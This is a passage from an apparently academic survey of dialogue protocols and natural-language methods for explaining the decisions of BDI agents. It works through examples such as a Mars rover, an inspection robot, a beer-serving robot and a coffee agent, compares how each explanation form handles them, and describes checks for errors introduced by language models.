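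For confirmatory dialogues, Dennis and Oren suggest asking why at every opportunity and accepting a claim only when there is no other move. Confirming the rover's second move in its normal run takes nine dialogue moves, counting the rover's, if the person accepts the three beliefs behind it. If the person questions everything, it takes 22, and the dialogue goes back to all three initial percepts. Dennis and Oren leave better strategies for these dialogues to future work.

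### The inspection robot: walls or barrels first

The second published example is a robot that inspects a site such as a nuclear waste store. It has two plans:

```
daily_inspection, barrels_scheduled -> do(inspect_barrels)
daily_inspection, wall_scheduled    -> do(inspect_wall)
```

In the 2021 version, the order of inspections in the list sets their priority, so barrels come before walls. Both inspections are due, and the robot inspects the barrels. The human thought walls came first.

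The human asks why the robot didn't inspect the wall at time 14, and the robot asks why it should have. The human claims that the robot selected the wall plan at time 13. The robot counters that it selected the barrel plan. The human then says that the wall plan ranks higher, which ends the dialogue after five moves.

Now the robot can see the mistake, because its own library has the opposite order. The human can see that the robot selected a different plan but not why, since the robot never mentioned its ranking. Dennis and Oren guarantee only that at least one participant can identify a disagreement, and here that participant is the robot, which didn't need the explanation. They later noted that telling the human about the disagreement is outside the scope of the dialogue but easy to do. In the rule-based version by Xu and colleagues, the dialogue includes this step and ends when a participant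 states which fact or rule the two don't share.

The disagreement strategy would miss this mistake. When the human claims the wall plan, the robot has a different plan in its trace, so the strategy requires it to ask why. The human says that a daily inspection was due and that the wall was scheduled. The robot agrees with both, and the dialogue ends. Participants can compare two plans only after both have been claimed, and nobody has mentioned the barrel plan. The robot knows that it and the human disagree about which plan it selected, but not that the ranking is the cause.

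A better rule would have the robot check its own trace to see whether the human's plan was applicable. If it wasn't, the robot should ask why the human thinks the robot selected it. If it was, the robot should name the plan it selected instead, so that they can compare priorities.

### When two plans tie and chance decides

In the 2022 version, both inspection plans have priority 2, so the robot chooses between them at random. The human in the example still believes that walls come first, and the dialogue has the same five moves. Dennis and Oren conclude that the robot now knows the source of the disagreement, because the plans have equal priority in its own library.

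But suppose the human has made no mistake. They have the same library as the robot, know that the plans tie, and agree with it about every belief and percept. The tie is broken at random, which gives the wall plan in the human's version of the run and the barrel plan in the robot's.

The first four moves can be the same as before. In the fifth, the human may again say that the wall plan has precedence, because the 2022 rules allow this for a plan of equal or higher priority. But the robot records that the human ranks the wall plan strictly higher, which is false. The listener's records are therefore no longer guaranteed to be correct, even though the human followed the rules.

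Whether the robot then reports a disagreement depends on how one reads the definition, which has two relevant tests:

- One test looks for a pair of plans that the robot ranks strictly and the human does not. The robot has only a tie, so this test finds nothing.
- The other looks for anything in the learned record of the human's library that is missing from the robot's own. If rankings count as part of the library, this test finds the human's supposed preference for the wall plan.

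Dennis and Oren's conclusion about their example requires the second test, but that test also makes the protocol report a disagreement over priorities where none exists. Using only the first test avoids the false report but misses the human's real mistake in the published example. No other test on the same records would avoid both errors, because the five moves leave the robot with the same information in both cases.

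The root-cause result also fails here. The robot and the human have different actions, but no plan, priority or percept explains the difference. A dialogue can still end with a `precedence` move, as the result guarantees, but that move doesn't identify the cause. The proof assumes that the same library and beliefs always lead to the same plan. This was true in the 2021 version, where plans had a strict order and a participant could claim precedence only for a plan that ranked higher. The 2022 version allowed ties but kept the same proof.

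The human could instead ask why the robot selected the barrel plan. The robot would say that an inspection was due and the barrels were scheduled, and the human would accept both. They would then correctly find that they disagree about which plan ran, but they would have no explanation for the disagreement.

Participants could fix this by stating the plans' actual priorities instead of only which plan takes precedence. If both give a priority of 2, they know the ranking isn't the problem. The protocol would also need a move for saying that the agent chose at random between tied plans, and the trace would need to record when it did so.

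### What the proofs require of the participants

Dennis and Oren assume that both participants apply the agent's rules perfectly, but a person may not. Suppose the human knows that the terrain became unsafe but overlooks that P3 requires safe terrain. The human claims that the rover selected P3, and the rover asks why. To close that question, the human has to claim every belief in P3's guard, including that the terrain was safe, which they can't honestly claim. The dialogue gets stuck because they have no legal reply that would close the question.

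Forgetting causes a similar problem. If the human once knew that the terrain was safe but forgot, no percept or plan removed the belief from their version. They could deny the belief, but they would have nothing to cite if the rover asked why. Dennis and Oren leave both kinds of mistake to future work and say that handling them would make the dialogue more suitable for people.

The protocol also has no move for withdrawing a claim. A person who learns that the terrain became unsafe will probably stop believing that P3 ran, but is still expected to finish the dialogue using their original version and correct it afterwards.

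One dialogue may find only one disagreement. If the human was wrong about the terrain and also about what triggers drilling, a dialogue about the second move may reveal only the first mistake. The human would then have to correct their version, work out what the rover would have done next, and start another dialogue if the actions still differed. Dennis and Oren don't specify how to make the correction. A program could rerun the agent with the new percept, but a person would have to do this mentally.

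The two traces must also place perception, selection and execution at the same times. A person who places a percept one round too late will therefore disagree with the agent about several beliefs, even if they understand why it stopped. The plan library must stay fixed during the run, which rules out agents that acquire new plans as they go.

### Whether anyone has tried it with people

Both published dialogues took place between two programs, one labelled as the human. In 2022, Dennis and Oren left a detailed evaluation with users of different levels of expertise for future work. They expected, based on results for other systems, that it would show the dialogue improves understanding.

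No such trial of the BDI protocol appears to have been published since. Winikoff and colleagues' 2026 list of evaluations of explanations cites several studies of BDI agents but none of this protocol.

Xu, Collenette and colleagues note in *Dialogue-Based Explanations of Reasoning in Rule-based Systems* that Dennis and Oren had not evaluated the claim that their dialogue helps users. The closest test is Xu and colleagues' study of a version for rule-based systems, in which 24 staff and students from a computer science department used a system that gives advice about Covid-19 restrictions. Each participant worked through two of six scenarios in which their facts or rules differed from the system's. Of the participants, 83.3% preferred the dialogue to a tree showing the system's reasoning, and 75% found it easy. In a study that 97 people completed, described in *Dialectical Reconciliation via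 Structured Argumentative Dialogues* (2023), a different kind of dialogue, based on exchanging arguments, led to better understanding than a one-off explanation.

These results are encouraging for dialogue in general, but they don't show that people can use the BDI protocol. The Covid system suggested follow-up questions, so users didn't have to work out which moves were legal. Its rules also had no priorities or time steps, and a person questioning a BDI agent would have to keep track of both.

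## Choosing the form of the conversation

Dennis and Oren's protocol is demanding to use because the person has to name plans, beliefs and times. Other ways of questioning an agent range from pressing a single button to holding a structured discussion among several experts. They differ mainly in how much the person has to say and how much the agent can learn about what the person thinks. Builders of expert systems faced the same choice decades ago.

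### What happened when expert systems printed their reasoning

Expert systems were early AI programs that gave advice in a field such as medicine by chaining if-then rules together. One of them, MYCIN, let users ask "How?" and "Why?". Gilbert (1989) writes in *Explanation and dialogue* that the answers took little extra work to produce. "Why?" meant "why are you asking me that?", and the program replied with the goals it was still working on. "How?" produced a proof trace, a record of the deductions behind a conclusion.

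Gilbert lists four faults in these traces. They followed the layout of the program's knowledge base, which users often found hard to understand. They included arithmetic and other internal steps, and repeated any deduction the program made twice. They gave tiny details to people who wanted an overview. They were not adjusted for what the user already knew. A later system, BLAH, was designed to fix this by removing whatever it assumed the user knew and splitting long explanations into parts.

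Traces helped developers. A trace shows rules applied to one case, so the reader has to work out which details of the case mattered. Only someone who already knows the rules well can do that. Traces were also bad at explaining why a program had not reached a conclusion, because they listed only the rules that had fired.

Editing a trace for a particular user requires guessing what they know, and a typical session provided very little evidence of that. In a dialogue, the first guess doesn't have to be right. Gilbert suggests a strategy of "maximum presumption", in which the speaker assumes the listener knows everything necessary and explains more only when asked. Most everyday conversation seems to work this way.

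The strategy fails if people don't ask. In the studies that Gilbert reviewed, explanations were common in conversations between people but rare when people used computers, even when a hidden person was giving the computer's replies. Users may not ask for explanations they don't expect to get, so a builder shouldn't assume that a user who doesn't ask has understood.

### A button with answers that open up

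*The “Why did you do that?” Button*, by Koeman, Dennis and colleagues, describes a 2019 prototype for Gwendolen, a BDI language. The prototype uses the same efficient logging that Koeman, Hindriks and Jonker had tested on game-playing agents. The user can ask why the agent performed an action, held a belief or had a goal.

An answer normally goes back only as far as the reason the agent chose a plan or started an intention. The user can click on parts of the answer to go further. For example, if a robot explains that it lifted some rubble partly because it believed it was at position (5,5), the user can click on that belief to find out where it came from. This is close to maximum presumption, since the agent says little unless the user asks for more.

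It leaves out some details that would matter to a developer, such as whether the earlier steps of the plan succeeded. But the prototype numbers each intention, so it can explain an agent that switches back and forth between tasks, whereas Winikoff's 2017 debugging method assumed that each plan ran to the end before anything else happened.

Users can't name a foil (an alternative to what the agent did) because the prototype can't answer "why not?" questions. The prototype also gets almost no information about users, because a click shows what they are curious about but not what they expected.

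Koeman and colleagues evaluated the button only informally, by showing sample explanations to the developers of a program that guides a drone between the legs of an oil rig. The developers thought the drone's operators would find the explanations useful. This is weak evidence, because developers were the one group for whom even proof traces had worked well.

### AskWhy and TellWhy messages

In AgentSpeaX, one agent asks another for an explanation by sending a message. Winikoff and colleagues added two message types to KQML, a language that agents use to communicate. An `AskWhy` message specifies an action, when it happened and, optionally, a foil. The reply is a `TellWhy` message with a set of explanatory factors. The asker suspends the intention that led to the question until the reply arrives, as it does for other questions. An agent can also send a `TellWhy` unprompted, for example to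 tell a teammate why it changed course.

This format suits programs because a monitoring system, another robot or the software behind a button could all send the same message. Winikoff and colleagues deliberately don't specify what the asker does with the reply. But the rules for answering `AskWhy` don't use earlier answers, so the agent may repeat itself, and the foil is its only clue to what the asker believes.

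The reply to a mistaken question could also be confusing. If the agent didn't do the action at the stated time, it sends back an empty set. It could also send back an empty set for an action it did do, if the question included a foil and the contrastive filter removed every factor. The asker couldn't tell whether the agent didn't do the action or none of its reasons bear on the foil. A builder should add a separate reply for actions the agent didn't do, like the `didnt` move in Dennis and Oren's protocol.

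### A protocol drawn from real conversations

Madumal, Miller and colleagues (2019), in *A Grounded Interaction Protocol for Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, started from how people actually explain things. They collected 398 explanation dialogues from interviews by journalists, chatbot sessions, Reddit question threads and supreme court transcripts. They labelled each piece by hand, for instance as a why-question, an explanation or a counterargument, and worked out a protocol from the order in which the labels appeared. In simplified form, it looks like this:

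```
question     -> explanation, or a question back to clarify
explanation  -> acknowledgement, follow-up question or argument
follow-up    -> further explanation
argument     -> acceptance, counterargument
                or further explanation
```

When an argument ends, the conversation can return to the explanation. A follow-up question is part of the same dialogue unless it changes the topic, which starts a new dialogue. For most kinds of dialogue in the transcripts, the most likely ending was an explanation, after which the listener gave no sign of having understood it.

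To test the protocol, Madumal and colleagues had 14 people play *Ticket to Ride*, a computer game about building railway routes. A program tracked where the opponent was looking and predicted the opponent's next moves. A hidden person then put the predictions into words and chatted with the player. In one exchange, the agent predicted a route from Pittsburgh to Houston, the player objected that the opponent was going to El Paso, and the agent agreed.

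Of the 101 dialogues, 96 fitted the protocol. The hidden person followed its rules, so that side of each conversation was bound to fit, but the players could type whatever they liked. The result is good evidence that people can talk to an agent this way without training, but not that they understood the predictions any better.

The other five dialogues broke the rules because moves overlapped, for example when an argument began before the previous exchange had closed. Gilbert had warned that planned dialogues tend to be too rigid, since neither side can predict what the other will say next or when. An agent that uses this protocol should probably accept an objection at any time.

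The protocol covers only the order of the moves, not what goes into an explanation. It also keeps no record of what each participant believes, because Madumal and colleagues couldn't observe beliefs in the transcripts. An agent could follow every rule while giving false reasons, so a builder would still have to take the reasons from the trace.

### Dialogues in which the person can argue

Some researchers, such as Douglas Walton, have built explanation around argument. As Madumal and colleagues describe it, Walton's model has an opening stage, an argumentation stage and a closing stage, which includes an examination to establish whether the listener has understood. Madumal and colleagues found no separate examination in their transcripts, where people just acknowledged what they had heard. But people can say "I see" without having understood, so an examination may be worth the awkwardness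 when a misunderstanding would be dangerous.

Winikoff and colleagues describe a framework by Panisson and colleagues that uses argumentation schemes, which are templates for common kinds of argument, to turn an agent's internal reasoning into ordinary language. They object that, like Dennis and Oren's protocol, the framework relies on machinery separate from the agent's execution.

Another approach, model reconciliation, treats a confusing decision as a mismatch between the agent's model of a task and the person's. In its usual form, the agent works out what to add to or remove from the person's model and tells them all at once. This requires the agent to know the person's model beforehand. *Dialectical Reconciliation via Structured Argumentative Dialogues* drops that requirement and lets the person's questions and objections bring out the differences. The framework, called DR-Arg (DR-HAI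 in an earlier version), has four moves:

| Move | Who may use it | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| `query` | The person | Asks for an argument for a decision, or for a premise the agent has used |
| `support` | The agent | Gives that argument |
| `refute` | Either | Gives a counterargument |
| `understand` | Either | Acknowledges the other side when no other move is available |

The last move is `understand` because the aim is for the person to see how the decision follows from what the agent knows. They don't have to agree with it. In the paper's worked example, the agent has no answer to the person's final counterargument, but both sides say that they understand, and the dialogue counts as a success.

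Vasileiou and colleagues, who designed DR-Arg, prove that every finished dialogue succeeds in this sense. The proof assumes that the person takes in the agent's arguments and drops whatever conflicts with them. This assumption is reasonable for a person learning what the agent thinks, but it doesn't guarantee that a real listener will follow the arguments. It also means that a correct objection can be recorded in the log without anyone having to act on it.

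The measure of understanding was how similar the two sets of knowledge became. In the worked example, the similarity was 0.90 after the dialogue and 0.50 after a one-off explanation. Part of that difference is built into the measure, because a longer exchange passes on more of what the agent knows. Simulated dialogues on randomly generated knowledge took from 5 to more than 120 moves, and few people would continue a dialogue for that long.

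Another risk of using DR-Arg for a BDI agent is that the agent may justify an action with reasoning that didn't produce it. In DR-Arg, any minimal, consistent set of facts that proves the decision counts as an argument for it, and in the published version the agent picks the shortest. To keep the answers faithful, a builder would have to limit the agent's arguments to beliefs and plan choices from the trace.

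*Dialogue-based Explanations for Logical Reasoning using Structured Argumentation* (2025) also takes this approach. Two agents exchange arguments, and what they disclose forms a tree that shows whether a given conclusion holds up.

### Questions about chains of deduction

Agents often infer one belief from others, for example that a room is dirty because there is debris in it. Dennis and Oren's protocol has no move for such an inference. Xu and colleagues, including Dennis, designed a dialogue for rule-based systems that covers inferences but not plans.

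The dialogue has two participants, who each start with some facts and some rules. They can ask "why?" or "why not?", say that something was an initial fact, name the rule they used to deduce it, or pass. Each keeps lists of what the other believes, what the other doesn't believe, which facts the other started with, and which rules the other has used.

In one example, the Covid-19 advice system says that Harry and Sara may not meet. The user asks why not, and the system asks why the user thinks they may. The user picks the relevant rule from a menu. The rule requires both people to be vaccinated, and the system can't prove that Harry is, so it asks why the user believes he is. The user replies that Harry's vaccination was an initial fact. This reveals that the system was missing that fact, and the dialogue ends.

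The study of this system compared the dialogue with a proof tree, and the results by scenario fit what Gilbert had reported about conclusions that a program fails to reach. In two of the six scenarios, the system couldn't prove something, so its tree was a single node marked "unprovable". No one who saw those trees worked out where their information differed from the system's. With the dialogue, everyone did in one of these scenarios and three quarters did in the other. The two forms differed little in most of the other scenarios. Only four people saw each form in each scenario, but the contrast makes sense because a one-node tree shows no reasoning for the reader to examine.

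This form is for disagreements. Someone who accepts the conclusion and just wants to know more has no way to start the conversation, and Xu and colleagues leave that case for future work.

### When nobody has the answer yet

The forms described so far explain something an agent has already decided or done. *An Explanation-oriented Inquiry Dialogue Game for Expert Collaborative Recommendations* (Shaheen, Budzynska and Sierra, 2025) presents a game in which participants give explanations while the group is still deciding. The participants are experts, human or artificial, who each know part of what the group needs, such as doctors discussing a diagnosis. The design draws on 14 medical publications about communication, many of them about meetings where specialists discuss cancer cases.

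Participants ask for an explanation if they accept a claim but don't see why it is true, a justification if they don't accept it, and a clarification if they don't understand a term. The others can learn something about what the asker believes from the type of request, which they often can't from a plain "why?" Whoever receives such a request must answer it before replying to anything else.

Participants have no move for "I disagree" and can't answer a recommendation by simply stating a rule against it. They can ask for reasons or make a recommendation of their own. This makes discussions longer, as Shaheen and colleagues accept, but it also makes disputes visible. In their example, one doctor recommends an extra thyroid test that another thinks unnecessary. When the second doctor asks for an explanation, the test comes off the list of agreed recommendations. In a version that allows a direct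 counterargument instead, the discussion ends sooner and the disputed test stays on the list.

The discussion ends only when everyone consents, and anything that nobody has challenged then counts as agreed. A hesitant participant could end up committed to something they doubt. Shaheen and colleagues tried the game with six final-year medical students, in two groups of three. One student said that a bare "I disagree" could feel personal and discourage people. The study was meant to find usability problems, and it is too small to show whether groups reach better decisions this way.

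This form suits a BDI agent that belongs to a team and needs its plan approved before it acts. It would be a slow way to find out why a robot has just stopped.

### The same question in two forms

Suppose the beer robot has ordered five beers. Its owner is sure there were two bottles behind the milk and wants to know why the robot placed the order.

If the robot had a why-button, it would answer that it chose the ordering plan because it was at the fridge and did not believe there was beer inside. The owner could click on the belief about being at the fridge and learn that it came from a percept, but they don't doubt that belief. They want to know why the robot did not believe there was beer. The prototype doesn't let them ask this kind of "why not?" question, even though the trace records when the robot lost its belief that there was beer.

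In DR-Arg, the owner would open with a `query` about the order, and the robot would support it with the same reasons. The owner could then refute one of these reasons by arguing that two bottles were behind the milk and that the robot would have noticed them. The robot would reply that a percept had removed its belief about beer in cycle 8. If the owner had no further objection, they would say they understood, and the dialogue would end after five moves.

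| | Why-button | DR-Arg |
|---|---|---|
| Who may ask | Only the owner | Only the owner, though both may give counterarguments |
| Can the owner object? | No | Yes |
| Does the robot learn what the owner believes? | No | Yes, as far as the owner's arguments reveal it |
| When does it stop? | When the owner stops clicking, or the reasons run out | When the owner has no new question or counterargument |

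After the second conversation, the robot has a record of the owner's claim about the bottles. DR-Arg doesn't make the robot check the fridge again, but a builder could have the objection trigger another check. However, the owner has to put the objection in a form the robot can process, either by choosing from a menu or with the help of a language model.

### Matching the form to the situation

No published trial seems to compare these forms on the same agent, so any recommendation has to rest mostly on their rules and a few small studies. A builder can also combine them, for instance with a button that sends an `AskWhy` message and opens a longer dialogue if the person objects to the reply. This would help most when the stakes are high and time is short, because an operator with a few seconds needs one brief answer. The longer dialogue can wait until the danger has passed, provided the agent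 has kept its trace.

| Time available | Who is asking | Stakes | Suitable form | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seconds | A user who knows the task but not the program | Low, or high with a dialogue to follow | Why-button | No objections or "why not?" questions |
| Any | Another program | Any | `AskWhy` and `TellWhy` | Needs the exact action and time |
| Minutes | A user with follow-up questions | Low to moderate | Madumal and colleagues' protocol, with reasons from the trace | Keeps no record of what the user believes |
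| Minutes | A user who knows the rules behind some advice and doubts the result | Moderate | Rule-based dialogue | Works only for disagreements |
| An hour or so | A user who wants to challenge a decision | Moderate to high | DR-Arg, limited to reasons from the trace | Can end with a valid objection unanswered |
| Hours, after the event | An investigator who knows the agent's plans | High | Dennis and Oren's protocol | Requires exact plans and times |
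| Hours, before the agent acts | A team of experts | High | Inquiry dialogue | Slow, and silence counts as agreement |

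## Putting the answer into words for a particular listener

An agent's reasons start out as formal factors such as `ncond not(garbage(r1))@2`, which few people can read. To turn them into sentences, a builder has to decide which factors the listener needs and how to phrase them. A mistake in either decision can make the explanation misleading, even when the trace is correct.

### From log to narrative to explanation

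Yan and colleagues designed their framework for three kinds of reader: developers who write the agent's code, designers who check it against its requirements, and end users who want to know what it is doing. Each group has its own level of explanation, called implementation, design and domain. The program works in three steps:

1. It reads the events that the platform logged while the agent ran.
2. It turns them into a narrative, a list of sentences in time order, by filling in templates such as `Goal [goal] created`.
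3. When someone picks an event in the narrative, it returns the earlier events that caused it. That part of the narrative is the explanation.

Only the implementation narrative comes straight from the log. The program writes the design narrative by looking for patterns in the implementation narrative. For example, if the agent selected a plan and then created an intention, the design narrative has a single sentence about a new intention. The design narrative leaves out internal actions, such as joining two pieces of text, because they matter only to someone working in the agent's programming language.

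Formally, each level has three parts:

```
level i = (E, b, ρ)

E      the kinds of event that exist at this level
b(e)   the events one level down that e stands for
ρ(e)   the events at the same level that explain e
```

Above the lowest level, `b(e)` cannot be empty, so a higher narrative can't contain an event with no basis in the log. The levels should also agree. If Y explains X at the design level, the lower-level events behind Y should help explain those behind X.

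The sample rules in the paper don't meet this last requirement. At the design level, they explain an action by giving the new intention, which includes the choice of plan, but at the implementation level they give only the goal. A developer would therefore learn less than a designer, unless the builder added the choice of plan to the implementation-level rules.

### One refused beer at three levels

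In this version of the beer robot, a health rule limits how many beers its owner may have in a day. The owner has passed the limit and asks for another, and the robot refuses. In shortened form, the refusal and its explanation look like this at each level:

| Level | The event | Its explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Implementation | `Send tell message to owner: msg(...)` | `Goal has(owner,beer) created` |
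| Design | `Executed action tell the owner too_much(beer)` | Intention `int-62` is handling the failure of the goal `has(owner,beer)` with the plan `too_much_beer`. |
| Domain | The robot refused to deliver the beer. | The robot found that the request went over the daily limit. |

Only the domain explanation mentions the limit. The rules for the other two levels link actions to intentions and goals, but never to beliefs. A developer can still find the limit by reading the whole implementation narrative, which prints the context condition of the chosen plan. A designer would see only that no ordinary plan applied. Yan and colleagues intend builders to replace these simple rules with better ones. The belief factors that AgentSpeaX computes would supply the missing link to beliefs.

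The implementation narrative is more useful for finding bugs. In one test, Yan and colleagues removed the line that updates the robot's beliefs after a delivery, and the robot ordered five more beers as soon as the first five arrived. The ordinary console output showed two deliveries and no error. The narrative showed that the robot had chosen the ordering plan, which meant it still did not believe there was beer in the fridge.

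The prototype covers only the implementation and design levels, not the level meant for end users. It reads the log after the run has finished and shows the narrative on a web page, where users can click on an event to see its explanation but can't ask why something did not happen. Yan and colleagues had not yet tested the tool on users. In its actual output, the plan for refusing beer appears as `p__3` because the programmer had not named it. Giving plans readable names would be an easy improvement.

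The domain level is harder to build because its events and causes have to come from people who know the application. Yan and colleagues suggest taking them from use cases, step-by-step descriptions of how someone uses the system. One of their sample rules turns a dropped `has(owner,beer)` goal, followed by the `too_much_beer` plan, into "beer request refused due to daily limits". They give no rule for the robot's check of the limit, the event that explains the refusal. The robot makes that check while testing a context condition, so the design narrative has no separate event for such a rule to use.

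Yan and colleagues still list the domain level as future work in a 2026 summary. According to the *Programme* of the 2026 workshop on Engineering Multi-Agent Systems (EMAS), they have since extended the framework from single agents to whole systems, including the agents' organisation, environment and interactions.

### Starting from the passenger's question

Mauri and Minor (2025), in *Towards Explainable BDI Agents for End-users*, start with the questions end users would ask. Their agents control a simulated fleet of electric trikes that carry passengers on request. In a small survey, potential passengers wanted to know, for example, "Why is my trike late?" No single goal or plan in the agent corresponds to lateness, so a program that explains only goals and plans has nothing to look up.

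In their design, the passenger picks a question from a list written in everyday language. Each question comes with candidate answers, and each candidate has a test that the program runs on the log. The question about lateness has two candidates: the trike had to charge first, or it had to finish another customer's trip. To test the second, the program does the following:

```
find when the trike committed to this passenger's trip
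find the customer trip it had committed to just before
find the latest end time recorded for that earlier trip
if that end time is after this passenger's start time:
    the earlier trip caused the delay
```

Another part of the system then puts the answers that pass into words. Mauri and Minor planned to use a language model for this, with prompts for different amounts of detail, but the full system was still under development. Their paper includes data structures and pseudocode, but no test with passengers.

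It is good to check answers before putting them into words, because the model then receives only answers that the log supports. But the program can give only the reasons someone thought to list. The simulated trikes have no information about traffic jams, so the program can't give a jam as a reason. The test can also stop too early. If slow charging delayed the previous customer's trip, and that trip then delayed this customer, the program would give the previous trip as the reason and not mention the charging.

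Some questions take much less work to answer. "When will you arrive?" requires only the latest value of one belief. "Why is this trike responsible for me?" has three possible answers, depending on whether the control centre or another trike passed on the request and how well this trike suited the request. The program can test each one by checking whether the log contains a particular kind of decision.

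### Writing the reason into the program

Rodriguez, Thangarajah and Davey (2024), in *Design Patterns for Explainable Agents (XAg)*, want programmers to build explanation into the agent from the start. A design pattern is a standard solution to a common programming problem. Theirs, TriQPAN, divides every decision into five steps:

| Step | What happens, for a search drone |
|---|---|
| Trigger | The battery level drops to low. |
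| Query | The drone looks up the information it needs, here the battery level. |
| Process | It applies its rule for choosing a destination. |
| Action | It sets its destination to base. |
| Notify | It stores a record of the trigger, the information, the rule and the action. |

Rodriguez and colleagues built the pattern into the part of the SARL agent language that handles goals and plans, so programmers who use that part get the records with little or no extra work. For other decisions, such as the drone's, programmers write the records themselves. In *Explainable Agents (XAg) by Design*, Rodriguez and Thangarajah (2024) urged the developers of other agent languages to do the same and proposed an open collection of such patterns.

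A simple template turns the drone's record into "BatteryLevelUpdated(LOW) so Going to (0, 0) because Recharge on LOW Battery". A user could probably work out what this means. However, the programmer typed the words after "because" next to the rule, and the program doesn't use them to decide anything. If someone later changed the rule but not the text, the drone would give a false reason.

Under this pattern, the same trigger and information must always lead to the same action, so a tester can check the record of any decision by rerunning the decision from it. If the result differs, the record is incomplete or wrong. Rerunning the decision wouldn't catch an outdated "because", since that text plays no part in the decision.

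When asked "why the kitchen?", the system for the coffee agent lists its ratings of 30% for the kitchen, 0% for the office and 0% for the shop. Rodriguez and colleagues admit that this is obscure. The full record shows that the kitchen's rating is 0.3 for bad coffee, multiplied by 1 because it costs nothing and by 1 because a staff card is available. It also shows that the office gets zero because Ann is out. Most people would find "Ann was out" far more meaningful than "0%", and the system could take that explanation from the existing record.

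### Templates or a language model

A template gives the same sentence every time, changing only the values in its slots, so someone can check each template once, before anyone uses the system. But a person has to write a phrase for every belief, goal and plan that might appear. Dennis and Oren's program uses a dictionary of such phrases, according to Mauri and Minor, and its answers suit experts in the field who also have some technical knowledge. Answers with many factors read like lists.

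A template can also misdescribe the agent's code. When the beer robot refuses, it tells its owner that the Department of Health allows no more than 10 beers a day. But its code makes it refuse only if it has already served more than 10, so the owner can get an eleventh beer before the robot refuses the twelfth. A builder should test each template against the condition it describes, including its boundary values.

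Language models can combine factors, put them in a sensible order and adjust the vocabulary to the reader, without needing a phrase for every belief. But they can also change the content in the process, so several recent systems leave the choice of content to another component. *Blending Ontologies and Language Models to Generate Sound and Natural Robot Explanations* (Olivares-Alarcos, Ahsan and colleagues, 2026) uses an ontology (a formal description of the concepts in a field) to keep a robot's explanations consistent, and a language model to make them fluent.

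*Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* (2025) applies a similar division to agents whose decisions can't be read directly. The method trains a decision tree to imitate the agent, then gives a language model the branch that led to the action. That branch may not match the agent's own reasons. A BDI agent with a trace doesn't need the imitation tree.

### ChatBDI translates in both directions

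*Let Me Talk to You!* (Gatti, Mascardi and Ferrando, 2025) describes ChatBDI, which puts a language model between people and Jason agents. The agents still exchange formal messages in KQML, and the model translates between KQML and natural language. Developers don't have to change the agents' source code, because ChatBDI sends a few extra plans to each running agent. These plans let the agent report its vocabulary, meaning its beliefs and the terms in its plans.

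When a person types a sentence, ChatBDI looks for the term in the agent's vocabulary that is closest in meaning. If nothing is close enough, it replies that it didn't understand. Otherwise, a language model classifies the sentence as a statement, a question or a request, and fills in the details of the term to make a formal message. The model also turns the agent's messages into sentences for the person.

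ChatBDI's explanations describe plans. A user can ask how the robot deals with `has(owner,beer)`, and the model puts all the relevant plans and their conditions into words. This tells the user what the robot might do, but not why it ordered beer this morning. AgentSpeaX could provide those reasons, and ChatBDI could translate its `AskWhy` and `TellWhy` messages because they are also in KQML.

Gatti and colleagues tested the step from sentences to formal messages on ten subjects, including banking, cooking and the domestic robot. They used small open models running on a laptop:

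| Task | Average accuracy | Best model |
|---|---|---|
| Find the right term in the agent's vocabulary | 82.9% | 87.3% |
| Identify the type of message | 63.6% | Over 90% |
| Write the exact content | 25.2% | 45% |

On average, the type and content were both right only 17.5% of the time. Some errors were trivial, such as a wrong capital letter, and simple clean-up code could fix them. Larger current models would probably do much better. Translation took around ten seconds, too slow for an operator in a hurry. Gatti and colleagues did not test translation in the other direction, so it is unclear how often ChatBDI's sentences change the agent's meaning.

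Given these numbers, having a model choose a question from a list looks better than having it write a formal one from scratch. Mauri and Minor suggest a similar approach as a later improvement, in which passengers would type freely and a model would match their words to one of the prepared questions. This would limit what people can ask, but a wrong match is easy to show to the person and correct.

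In *Combining LLMs with Logic-Based Framework to Explain MCTS* (2025), An, Wang and colleagues turn free-form questions into logical statements and look for evidence in the records of a planner that searches through possible futures. The planner isn't a BDI agent. Gatti and colleagues also describe a Jason system by Frering and others that uses GPT-4o to interpret spoken-style instructions, but the only command it handles is to go to a place.

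### Catching mistakes in the wording

A misread question can change the agent's beliefs as well as produce an irrelevant answer. In KQML, a `tell` message makes the receiving agent add a belief. If the owner types "Tell me if there's beer in the fridge" and the model treats this as a statement, the robot may believe that there is beer in the fridge and act on it. Gatti and colleagues found this kind of error with questions that don't look like questions. A channel meant only for explanations should therefore block every message that the model doesn't classify as a question.

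The coffee factors show how wording can go wrong in the other direction:

| Fault | What the agent computed | What the model might write | Check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Added reason | It preferred the kitchen to the shop. | "I chose the kitchen because it's free." | Match every reason in the text to a computed factor. |
| Dropped condition | Ann was out, and it preferred the kitchen to the shop. | "I preferred the kitchen." | Look for every factor that the text was supposed to include. |
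| Changed meaning | It did not believe that Ann was in. | "I knew Ann was out." | Compare how each factor appears, including "not" and the time. |
| Misread question | The user asked about the card. | An answer about the coffee | Repeat the question in template words and let the user correct it. |

The factor records only Jo's preference, and Jo might have had some reason for it other than kitchen coffee being free, even though it is free. The changed meaning matters because the agent merely lacked the belief that Ann was in. If she was in her office all along, "I didn't think Ann was in" is true, but "I knew Ann was out" is false.

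The first two checks amount to comparing two sets:

```
added   = factors found in the text - factors chosen for it
dropped = factors chosen for it - factors found in the text
```

If either set is not empty, the program can prompt the model again or use a template instead. Finding the factors in the text is the difficult part, and probably needs a second model. The second model should pick factors from the list rather than write them out, because ChatBDI was much better at finding terms than at writing exact content. It also needs a "none of these" option, or it may match an invented reason to the most similar real factor. A builder can test the checker by adding false reasons to good answers and counting how many it catches.

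All this works only if the program chooses the factors before the model starts writing. If the model receives all six and an instruction to be brief, nobody can tell whether a missing factor was a sensible cut or a mistake.

### The same coffee for a developer and an end user

The earlier coffee example had six factors for the question "why did you get your own card?". For a developer, the answer could be:

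> The agent ran `getOwnCard` as part of `getKitchenCoffee`. `ownCard` and `staffCardAvailable` were true. `getOfficeCoffee` did not apply because `AnnInOffice` was not true. `getOthersCard` and `getShopCoffee` also applied, but the agent preferred the options it chose.

This keeps every factor and uses the names from the program, so the developer can search for them in the code. A visitor who has just watched the agent go off to fetch a card needs something else:

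> I wanted coffee from the kitchen, and the machine there needs a staff card. I had my own and preferred using it to borrowing a colleague's.

| Factor | For the end user | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Wanted kitchen coffee | Kept | It shows what the card was for. |
| Had its own card | Kept | It made the action possible. |
| A staff card was available | Cut | Having a card of its own already implies this. |
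| Ann was not in her office | Cut | It explains the choice of the kitchen, and the question was about the card. |
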